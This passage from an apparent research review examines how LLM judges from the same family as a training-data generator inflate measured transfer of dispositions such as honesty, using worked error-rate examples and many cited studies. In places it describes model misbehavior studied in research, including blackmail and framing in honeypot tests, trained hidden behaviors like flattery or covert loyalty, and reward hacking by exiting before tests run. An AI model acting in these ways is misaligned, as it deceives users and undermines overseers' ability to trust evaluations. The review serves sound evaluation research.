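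Leakage also occurred when the student learned from the judge only indirectly. One Mistral model was trained on a judge's answers and then wrote training data for a second, fresh Mistral model. The second model never saw the judge's own text, but the score was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the first model answered different prompts. An experimenter could therefore have a leakage problem without knowing it, for instance by generating data with a small open model whose developers had trained it on Claude's outputs.

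Using another model from the generator's family as the judge lowered the score more. It fell to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The 2.8% may partly reflect weaker judging, since two judges that pick at random will also agree on win rates near 50%.

Leakage varied widely with the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the generator's answers produced leakage of 23.6%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a student to produce the answer that a judge preferred from a pair, produced only 5.2%. Placing four of the generator's answers in the prompt, with no training, produced −2.7%. In the DPO experiment, the student first learned from human-written data and then wrote both answers in each pair itself, so the generator only chose between them. The lower DPO result suggests that most of the leakage comes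 from copying the generator's text, although DPO may simply have changed the student less.

Smaller students tended to have higher scores. In the Llama 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter student scored 26.8% and the 8-billion-parameter student scored 23.4%. The trend is uneven in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the 3-billion-parameter student had the highest score, 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur in every example, such as formatting. If so, the small open models common in disposition experiments are a poor choice for limiting this bias.

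The kind of question mattered too. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage, while writing and programming showed more.

### Favor without recognition

The judges did poorly at recognizing their own students' answers. Shown two answers, GPT-4o identified its student's 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Shown one answer at a time, the judges were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time. The answers did contain enough information to identify their source, since BERT, a small text classifier trained on the students' answers, could tell which of the three students had written one 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

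Judges' favor for their students is hard to explain if they must recognize a text before they favor it. Gemini showed the strongest favor for its students but identified their answers no better than chance. Familiarity with the text explains this more easily, though asking judges directly may miss some internal form of recognition. Llama's accuracy of 29.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it detected some difference between the answers but usually attributed them the wrong way round.

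To find out which traces matter, the researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the students' answers without changing their content. Gemini 2.0 replaced the retired Gemini 1.5 as a judge. For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriter neutralized style, 9.8% when it neutralized formatting, and 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, neutralizing style or formatting reduced leakage from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while changing the wording barely reduced it.

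Surface features seem to account for part of the favor, up to about half in one pair. Some of the reduction may come from the rewriting itself, because it makes both students' answers sound partly like Qwen's. The remaining favor could come from leftover style or from agreement with the judge about what a good answer contains.

### Are these errors or differences in taste?

GPT-4o may prefer its own student for a defensible reason, such as thoroughness, so showing that the favor is an error requires human verdicts.

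Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers with human labels and counted GPT-4's mistakes in each direction. Mistakes in favor of the target's answers were 17.8 percentage points more common than mistakes against them. Instructing GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce the difference (it was 18.3 points), but adjusting the verdicts with similar held-out examples reduced it to 7.3. However, the paper describes the pairs in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student such as Vicuna, a small open model trained on GPT outputs. According to the appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4, which was the "target". If the target was GPT-4, the 17.8 points would measure self-preference, not leakage.

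Public rankings are weaker evidence. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on average than they did in human votes. With only three such models in a list of 41, the difference could easily have another cause.

### Shared mistakes

A judge can also favor a model because the two make the same mistakes. If the student repeats one of Claude's factual errors, Claude will mark the answer as true, whatever its style. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied this by measuring how much more often models give the same answers than their accuracy alone would produce.

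Their measure is called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products, then averages over all questions. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement expected from two unconnected models of the same accuracy. If both are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they agree on the right answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3%, for a total of 52%. If they in fact agree 76% of the time, then

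$$\kappa_p = \frac{0.76 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.5.$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

The test used 8,707 hard questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

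Across all models, those more similar to a judge received higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still significant for all nine judges. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so similarity accounted for 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it is based on the multiple-choice answers, while the judges graded free-response answers. The 39 models also include some from the judges' own families, so a preference for family style could contribute to the result. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

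Kim, Garg and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The researchers then treated one model as the judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The calculation compares only the chosen options, so a preference for a style of writing can't affect it.

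Using a judge from a different model family may not remove shared mistakes. Both studies found that more capable models make more similar errors, even across developers. More recently, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and stronger correlations among accurate frontier judges from different companies.

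Neither Goel's group nor Kim's trained a student on the judge's text and checked whether the two models' mistakes became more alike. Distillation, or training a student on a stronger model's outputs, does make their writing more alike. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a Llama judge tried to tell a Qwen teacher's answers from its student's. Among the judge's choices that didn't depend on the order of the answers, 65.8% were correct before distillation and 58.1% afterward.

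### A newer test that found no leakage

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* provides the best evidence against leakage, and its setup is similar to the honesty example. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote conversations in which a coach gives feedback to dental hygiene students. The researchers trained IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these conversations, holding back a tenth of each set for validation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored 200 answers from each version on seven measures, including correctness and safety.

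If Claude favored students of Claude, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. Of the 14 changes (seven measures for each of two students), nine were statistically significant, three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction. No measure moved as predicted for both students. On correctness, for example, which was scored from 0 to 1, Claude's score rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen student and fell by 0.053 for the Granite student.

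However, the design could easily have missed leakage. Even the smallest training set contained 900 Claude conversations, which may be enough to teach a model Claude's style. Claude also wrote all of the training data at every size, so the generator's share of the data, which predicted leakage in the earlier study, never varied. The judge was a newer model from the same family as the generator, which reduces the expected effect.

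Both judges also had Claude's answers as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness. A student that imitated Claude would match the reference and could score well with either judge, so comparing the judges would not reveal this advantage. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) guards against this problem in its distillation experiment by never grading against the teacher's answer and by excluding the teacher's and student's model families from the judging panel.

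Other projects have run into the problem without isolating it. *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) used GPT-4.1 both to write training data for a programming tutor and as one of a panel of judges. The paper warns that this affects how far its machine-judged results can be trusted, and says that GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model on the panel likely still overrated their own answers.

### Trained dispositions

All of this evidence concerns helpfulness, knowledge or professional feedback. No published study appears to have measured preference leakage for a trained disposition such as honesty, though several have measured something similar.

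Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, trained a small model to vary its manner when giving personal advice, so that it comforts some people and challenges others. Gemma graded replies during training. In a preliminary check, Gemma chose the best of 64 replies to each of 256 situations, and a Qwen judge scored the same choices. Qwen's scores improved only 28% as much as Gemma's for how well the replies matched a human adviser's approach, and 56% as much for quality.

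Measured by Qwen's scores, an experimenter who relied on Gemma would have overstated the change in approach more than threefold. This is not leakage from a generator, because the model to be trained wrote all the replies. Picking the highest of 64 scores also favors replies that Gemma happened to overrate, so some of the gap would appear with any second judge. In an actual training run that rewarded quality, the two judges' scores rose almost equally, by 0.38 and 0.41 points on a 7-point scale.

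Two other studies use judges from different families, but neither trains a disposition on one judge's prose. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used one judge to train models that rank children's stories by cultural fit, and a judge from another family to test them. Those models only select stories, so they have no behavior of their own to grade. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) changed models' behavior with prompts and had four judges from different families score the same 200 pairs of responses. Some effects held up across judges, but the paper treats two others as specific to its main judge, which is related to one of the tested models.

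The size of leakage for honesty is hard to predict from the chat results. When GPT-4o sorted the judges' stated reasons by topic, leakage was higher for fairness and responsibility than for completeness, which suggests that moral judgments are more susceptible to it. But the chat judges chose an overall favorite from two answers, while an honesty judge usually asks one narrow question about a single answer. Li and colleagues did not test that format, and self-preference is generally weaker when judges don't compare answers side by side.

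## How can one family in all three roles inflate measured disposition transfer?

A judge's favoritism inflates measured disposition transfer only when it raises the student's score more than the control's. In the honesty example, if Claude overrated both Qwen models equally, the measured transfer would not increase.

### What subtracting the control removes

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10. The average score of model $m$ is then roughly

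$$\text{score}_m = B_m + L + F_m.$$

Here $B_m$ is the score that the model's behavior deserves, $L$ is the judge's leniency toward all models, and $F_m$ is its extra favor for this model's text. Subtracting the control ($c$) from the student ($s$) gives

$$\text{measured transfer} = (B_s - B_c) + (F_s - F_c).$$

Leniency has dropped out. The first bracket is the true transfer and the second is inflation.

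Suppose the control deserves a 5 and the student a 6, and the judge adds 1 point to every score. If the judge also adds 0.8 points for Claude-like prose, which only the student writes, the control scores 6.0 and the student 7.8. The measured transfer is 1.8 points, of which 0.8 is inflation. If the control had learned the same prose from Claude texts unrelated to honesty, it would score 6.8, and the measured transfer would be the correct 1 point.

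A judge's self-preference can inflate measured transfer only if training makes the judge favor the student more than the control, so both models' writing style before training matters. A Claude student and its control already write like Claude, so most of a Claude judge's favor should cancel out. A Qwen student has more of Claude's style to learn, and a control trained on ordinary chat learns little of it. Inflation may therefore be larger when the student and judge come from different families, even though that design looks safer.

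### Yes-or-no grades

Leniency cancels less neatly when the judge simply marks each answer honest or dishonest. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of honest answers that it marks honest. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of dishonest answers that it marks honest. If a model's true honesty rate is $p$, then

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}.$$

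Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges, along with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an example judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would estimate accuracy at 30% for a model that is never right and 90% for one that is always right. The estimate would be correct only for a model that is right 75% of the time, because the two kinds of error then cancel out.

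Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that training did nothing for honesty, and both the student and the control answer honestly 40 times out of 100. The judge has a TPR of 0.95 for both, so it passes 38 of the 40 honest answers from each. It also wrongly passes 6 of the control's 60 dishonest answers, an FPR of 0.10, and 9 of the student's 60, an FPR of 0.15, because the student's answers sound like Claude. The measured honesty rates are therefore 44% for the control and 47% for the student, which shows a transfer of 3 points when the true transfer is zero.

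A more lenient judge does more damage:

| Judge | FPR for control | FPR for student | Observed rate, control | Observed rate, student | False transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.15 | 44% | 47% | 3 points |
| Lenient | 0.30 | 0.45 | 56% | 65% | 9 points |

In both rows, the judge passes the student's dishonest answers 1.5 times as often as the control's, but the false transfer triples from the first row to the second. As with the judges of code, it depends on the difference between the two pass rates, not their ratio.

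A difference of 15 percentage points is large but not absurd, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a difference of 13 points in the code test by Pombal and colleagues. But it was grading its own programs in that test, and it may show much less favor to a student that has only picked up some of Claude's habits.

Asking more questions does not remove this inflation. With 100 questions per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a false transfer of 3 points is not statistically significant. With 5,000, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the same false transfer becomes significant.

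This kind of inflation is also smaller when training works better. If the student had truly reached 90% honesty, only 10 of its 100 answers would be dishonest, and a 15-point rise in the FPR would add 1.5 points. The inflation is worst when training has failed, so an experimenter relying on the judge could mistake a null result for a modest success.

### When judge error hides a real effect

Judges can also make real transfer look smaller. Writing $J$ for TPR minus FPR, the measured transfer is

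$$J_c\,(p_s - p_c) + (1-p_s)(\text{FPR}_s - \text{FPR}_c) + p_s(\text{TPR}_s - \text{TPR}_c).$$

The first term is the true transfer multiplied by $J_c$, the judge's $J$ for the control. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The other two terms come from the judge treating the student differently from the control.

Suppose training raises honesty from 40% to 60%, and the lenient judge treats both models alike, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30. The observed rates are 56% and 69%, so the measured transfer is 13 points instead of the true 20. If the judge also favors the student's style, raising the student's FPR to 0.45, the student's observed rate is 75% and the measured transfer is 19 points. This is close to the true value only because the favoritism offsets the error from leniency. A total that matches human labels in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that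 the judge will be accurate in the next.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much $J$ varies between the models under test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with an answer key. On biology questions, the Gemma judge had a $J$ of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma's. With a $J$ of 0.18, a true change of 20 points would be measured as less than 4 points.

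Family does not seem to explain that gap, because the Mistral judge showed nearly the same one (0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma). An unrelated judge can therefore make errors at very different rates when grading two models. On math, where the models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, Mistral's raw verdicts gave a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

Correcting the observed rates can make matters worse if the experimenter measures the judge's errors on only one model. Rogan and Gladen's correction solves the equation above for $p$:

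$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In the earlier example of the lenient judge and the student that learned nothing, applying the control's error rates to both models gives a corrected rate of 40% for the control, which is right, but 54% for the student. The correction therefore increases the false transfer from 9 points to 14. Fiedler shows that this error grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is largest with poor judges, whose grades most need correcting.

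A related judge might also be stricter with the student. If it shares the generator's standards, it may detect when the student copies Claude's way of apologizing but never corrects the mistake. Suppose the lenient judge's FPR were 0.20 for the student and 0.30 for the control, with both models still honest 40% of the time. The student's observed rate would be 50% and the control's 56%, so training that had no effect would appear to have reduced honesty. Such reversals have occurred when judges graded their own text, as with the two Llama judges on medical questions.

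When the disposition is harmful, a judge that favors the student's prose may overlook some of its lies or threats. This leniency makes training look more effective than it was if the goal was to reduce such behavior, and less effective if researchers deliberately trained the behavior in to create a test case.

### What each role adds

The student learns from the generator's conversations when to apologize, and it also picks up the generator's style of apologizing. The earlier experiments on preference leakage suggest that most of the judge's favoritism comes from the student copying the generator's text.

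The model that writes the test prompts can't inflate measured transfer by itself, because prompts affect what the student does and not how the judge grades it. But prompts that resemble the training data may draw out the learned style more often. If the lenient judge favors the student only when it writes in Claude's style, the 9 points of false transfer fall to about 7 when 80% of the prompts bring out that style, and to about 2 when 20% do.

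Familiar prompts raise a separate problem. A student may be honest in the kinds of situations Claude tends to invent but much less honest elsewhere. The experimenter would then overestimate how far the disposition had spread, even if the judge graded every answer correctly.

The model that writes the test prompts can change their political slant. In tests of Anthropic's *Bloom* tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) asked different models to write questions about political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did.

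They also varied the model that plays the user and runs the conversation, keeping the scenarios and judge the same. One test compared an ordinary model with a version told to become peppier as a conversation goes on. The two versions' average scores differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and by about 6 points when the other models did. An experimenter who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the instruction barely worked.

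Prompts written by one model do not necessarily give an advantage to other models in its family. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, tested this by giving GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 prompts written by OpenAI's o3 and by DeepSeek-R1. Both models scored 10 to 12 points lower on DeepSeek-R1's prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4o on both sets. The prompts differed in difficulty, but neither family gained an advantage from its own. The experiment did not train a student on the prompt writer's text, so it does not show whether familiar prompts bring out a learned style.

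The judge gives the student higher scores for its style. It can also share the generator's interpretation of the disposition.

### Shared values are different from shared style

A test might ask the student model to write an ad for a used car with a repaired gearbox. The student's ad opens with a promise to be completely upfront but never mentions the repair. If a Claude judge marks the ad honest because of its tone, the judge has a style bias, and its verdict is wrong under any sensible definition of honesty.

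The student's ad might instead mention the repair in blunt prose unlike Claude's, while the control's ad leaves it out. A Claude judge that counts the omission as deception would pass the student and fail the control. Human readers who expect ads to leave things out might pass both. The judge and the readers would then disagree about what honesty requires, but the student would really have learned to disclose more.

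Whether this second case counts as inflation depends on what the experimenter claims. A judge that applies Anthropic's definition of honesty is appropriate if the claim is that the student learned honesty as Anthropic defines it. But if the claim is that ordinary people would find the student more honest, the judge's stricter standard makes the transfer look too large.

A grader that shares the generator's values can also share its blind spots, and will then approve the generator's mistakes whether or not it favors the generator's prose. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. They had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and kept transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on transcripts selected by a language-model judge helped a little.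 Selecting them by the scores of a preference model, which Anthropic uses to rate answers during training, worked even less well. The researchers believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in this setting.

### Five studies compared

Recent experiments on trained dispositions assign the three roles in different ways. Bloom belongs with them as a testing tool, although its researchers created the test behaviors with instructions rather than training.

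| Study | Source of the disposition | Source of the test prompts | Grader | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude | Mainly Anthropic's honeypot scenarios | Automated, family unclear | Claude |
| *AuditBench* | Claude | Claude, with the same pipeline | A language model, family unclear | Llama and Qwen |
| *Bloom* | Instructions in the prompt | Mainly Claude | Mainly Claude | Claude, for the test behaviors |
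| *Shallow Beliefs* | Claude | Partly Claude | Mostly Claude, with a program for two tests | Llama |
| *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* | GPT, GLM and Gemini | Claude templates that a program fills in | A program, for the main test | Gemma and GLM |

Kutasov and colleagues report a drop in misbehavior that is too large for judge bias to explain easily. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of honeypot runs before the new training and in 15% after training on examples of Claude resisting temptation. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included careful ethical reasoning.

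Suppose the training had changed nothing, but a grader that once caught every case began to miss some. The measured rate would fall from 22% to 3% only if the grader missed 86% of cases, which is hard to believe when the behavior is blackmail or framing someone for a crime. A fall from 22% to 15% would require it to miss only about a third, so the smaller improvement is less certain.

Claude wrote all the training sets, so a preference for Claude's style also can't easily explain the differences in their results. One set consisted of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each reply at the end to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The misbehavior rate was about 1% with that final rewrite and 19% without it.

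Training on only 3 million tokens of the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment, ahead of training on up to 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. A judge that rewarded exposure to Claude's prose should have preferred the models trained on more tokens. These comparisons do not rule out an influence of shared values, because the rewriting made the data fit the constitution more closely, and a grader might apply the same standard.

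Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, come closer to the honesty example. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests, so that others could practice finding them. They trained some versions on 3,000 conversations in which Claude acted out the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 Claude-written documents describing it. The control was Llama without this training, so it had not learned Claude's prose from either source.

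The researchers checked that the training had worked by reusing the pipeline that had produced the conversations. They told the prompt writer to look for scenarios that would strongly bring out the behavior and set the trained model apart from an untrained one. This is a sensible way to confirm that a behavior exists, but because it measures the behavior under favorable conditions, the rates are weaker evidence of how often it would appear in ordinary use.

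A language model then scored 50 conversations per trained model, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier in a separate test of whether models confess to their behavior. They describe the grader of the behavior itself only as an LLM classifier, so Claude may not have filled all three roles.

Even with a Claude grader, inflation would probably vary between the 14 behaviors. Inserting canned answers to pass a programming test is easy to distinguish from a writing style. Flattery is harder, because a warm, encouraging manner is part of both the behavior and a chatbot's style, so a student that learned only the manner could score as a flatterer. The paper concludes only that every trained model showed its behavior more than the untrained Llama did. It doesn't claim a precise transfer rate, so a few points of inflation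 would matter only where that gap was small.

*Bloom* offers the most direct check of a Claude judge against people. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had repeatedly improved the judges' instructions in response to these two models' mistakes, and they say this probably helped the two models rank highest.

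A correlation of 0.86 means that Opus 4.1 ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order as people did. It does not show that the scores were right, since adding one point to every score would not change the correlation. Detecting favoritism toward one group of models would require comparing the judge's errors between groups, and 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviors are too few for that. The researchers did check the cases where Opus 4.1 and the human scorer strongly disagreed, and found no systematic error.

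The researchers also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to behave oddly. It could for nine of ten behaviors, all except self-promotion. The ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the small measured difference was correct, but the researchers had to read the transcripts to rule out a failure of the judge.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used Claude for nearly everything except the student model, Llama 3.3 70B. Three Claude models produced about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The researchers trained Llama on these documents to see whether it would adopt this view, and whether the view would stop it from becoming misaligned in other ways once it learned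 to reward hack.

Jose and Stastny measured the first effect with eight tests of whether the model had absorbed the documents' claims. Claude judged six of them. In the other two, the model chose between fixed options and a program recorded its choice. The results of both kinds of test indicated that the model had adopted the documents' view. They call this agreement a consistency check, not a validation of the judges. That is fair, because choosing an option is easier than defending a belief in a debate.

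Claude's task in the six judged tests also left less room for favoritism than an honesty test would. Claude read a true account and a fictional one, in random order, and decided which the model's answer matched. Liking the model's style would give Claude no reason to choose one account over the other. Claude could still have matched an answer to the fictional account because both used some of the documents' phrasing.

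In the second result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the misalignment tests and rated the models trained on Claude's documents as worse. After learning to reward hack, those models had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to reward hack without training on the documents. A judge that favored Claude-like text would have made this difference smaller. Claude's grading could have inflated it only by being especially strict with the models trained on its documents, and nobody has tested that.

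### Scoring choices instead of prose

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, avoided using a judge in their main experiment. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model on one set, then on examples in which both approaches lead to the same crew, and tested it on cases where the approaches lead to different crews.

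The model answers with the name of a crew. The charter determines exactly one correct crew for each voyage, so a program can grade the answer, and polite phrasing doesn't affect the score. Claude Fable 5 wrote 100 prompt templates, but a program filled in the details, and the researchers kept ten templates for testing. The control received the same amount of unrelated text.

This design can detect both success and failure. After training on the charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. Changing 2% of the practice examples to favor the cheapest crew lowered that rate to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions knew the charter's rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A judge from any family could have missed the reversal if it graded only what the models said about their values.

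The method is limited because picking a crew is a narrow skill in a fictional setting, and many dispositions don't reduce to a choice between named options. A program can check whether a model disclosed a specific fact, but not whether its explanation was misleading as a whole.

### Has anyone measured the inflation directly?

No published study appears to have directly measured inflation in the measured transfer of a trained disposition. Doing so would require the judge's error rates for both the student and the control, determined by comparison with something other than another language model. The five studies above do not report these rates, so their results can make inflation more or less plausible but can't show how large it is.

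*ArGen* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much changing the judge can matter. The study trained a model to follow a set of policies, including staying within its assigned subject. The model's score for staying on subject improved by 79.1% when graded by Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the family that had supplied scores during training, and by 70.9% when graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had played no part in training. The two judges almost agreed on how far outright violations had fallen, by 87.9% and 88.2%. The gap in the graded score may reflect favor for answers that the model had learned to tailor to Gemini, but the judges could also differ for other reasons, and neither is an independent standard.

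The dental-coaching experiment in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* is the closest match to the full setup. Its 200 test scenarios came from the same set of Claude-written conversations as the training data, so Claude filled all three roles when the Claude judge graded. But its finding of no leakage concerns coaching quality, not a disposition. The study also can't show which judge was more accurate, because no dental hygiene expert had graded the answers.

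## Does a mixed-judge panel remove the inflation?

Adding judges from other families dilutes a related judge's favoritism, but it does nothing about favoritism that all the judges share. Suppose one related judge adds $b$ points to the measured transfer and each of the other $k-1$ judges adds $c$. The average of the panel then adds

$$\frac{b}{k} + \frac{c(k-1)}{k} = c + \frac{b-c}{k}.$$

In the honesty example, suppose Claude adds 9 points, while a GPT judge and a Gemini judge add 3 each because they also give higher scores to the student's polished apologies. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the inflation of the transfer from 9 points to 5. If each additional unrelated judge also adds 3 points, the inflation falls to 4.2 with five judges and 3.7 with nine, but it stays above 3 however many join.

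Some judges may err in the other direction. A Qwen judge might prefer the control, which still writes more like Qwen than the student does. If a Qwen judge that subtracted 3 points replaced the Gemini judge, the panel's inflation would fall to 3 points. But an experimenter can't count on the judges' errors having opposite signs.

### Averaging, voting and leaving out the related judge

Leaving Claude out of the panel reduces the inflation to 3 points. As long as the unrelated judges inflate scores less than Claude does, no average that includes Claude can have less inflation. But excluding Claude may remove the most accurate judge available, or the one that best applies Anthropic's definition of honesty.

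The effect of majority voting is harder to predict than that of averaging. Suppose again that both models are honest in 40 of 100 answers. The two unrelated judges each wrongly pass 30% of the control's dishonest answers and 35% of the student's, which gives 3 points of false transfer. Claude wrongly passes 30% and 45% respectively, which gives 9 points. If the three judges err independently, the majority passes 21.6% of the control's dishonest answers and 32.7% of the student's. The false transfer is 6.7 points, more than the 5 from averaging.

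| Judges | Average of all three | Majority of all three | Average without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, independent errors | 5.0 points | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Strict, independent errors | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Lenient, errors on the same answers | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

(The strict judges pass 10% of the control's dishonest answers. Claude passes 25% of the student's and the others pass 15%.)

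Claude's influence on a vote depends on how often the two unrelated judges disagree. In the top row they split on 45.5% of the student's dishonest answers, and Claude decides each of those cases. Strict judges split less often. In the bottom row the unrelated judges never split, so Claude's extra leniency has no effect, but the 3 points that they share remain in the vote.

Averaging is also vulnerable to a single malfunctioning judge. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias standard polling without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine scores. A fixed scale from 1 to 10 limits this bias, but one judge that gives every student answer a 10 could still ruin a small panel's average. In the honesty example, the median of the three judges' transfer estimates is 3 points. Like leaving Claude out, taking the median protects against one unusual judge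 but does not remove $c$.

### Evidence that panels help

The case for mixed panels largely comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers replaced one large judge, GPT-4, with three small ones from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For factual questions, each judge marked an answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. For chat answers, the researchers averaged the scores because three judges using a five-point scale often produced no clear majority.

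On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, so the panel's advantage over its best member was small. GPT-4's poor result on the first set was partly due to its instructions, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel cost about a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

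Verga and colleagues also checked whether judges overrated some models more than others. For each model, they subtracted the accuracy score humans gave it from the judge's score. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. This is the right kind of evidence for a training experiment, because inflation comes from a judge treating two models differently. However, the judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer contained it, which leaves much less room for subjective judgment than a question about honesty does.

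Pombal and colleagues directly tested whether a panel reduces self-preference. Their panel used the largest judge from each of five families and decided every criterion by majority vote. The table gives the rate at which the judge or panel wrongly passed a model's failing code, divided by the rate for models from other families.

| Model that wrote the code | Model judging itself | Committee judging the model |
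|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The committee lowered the ratio significantly for every model except Qwen, but it still wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's own vote can't fully explain this, because a majority of five needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must also have passed each of those failures. Those judges may favor the same kind of code as GPT-5, or GPT-5's bugs may be hard for any model to spot. The ratios of 0.48 and 0.41 for Llama and Gemma suggest that difficulty matters, since the committee has no obvious reason to be biased against those models and their bugs may be easier to spot.

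The committee made little difference on IFEval's simple instructions. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.19, but no single change was statistically significant.

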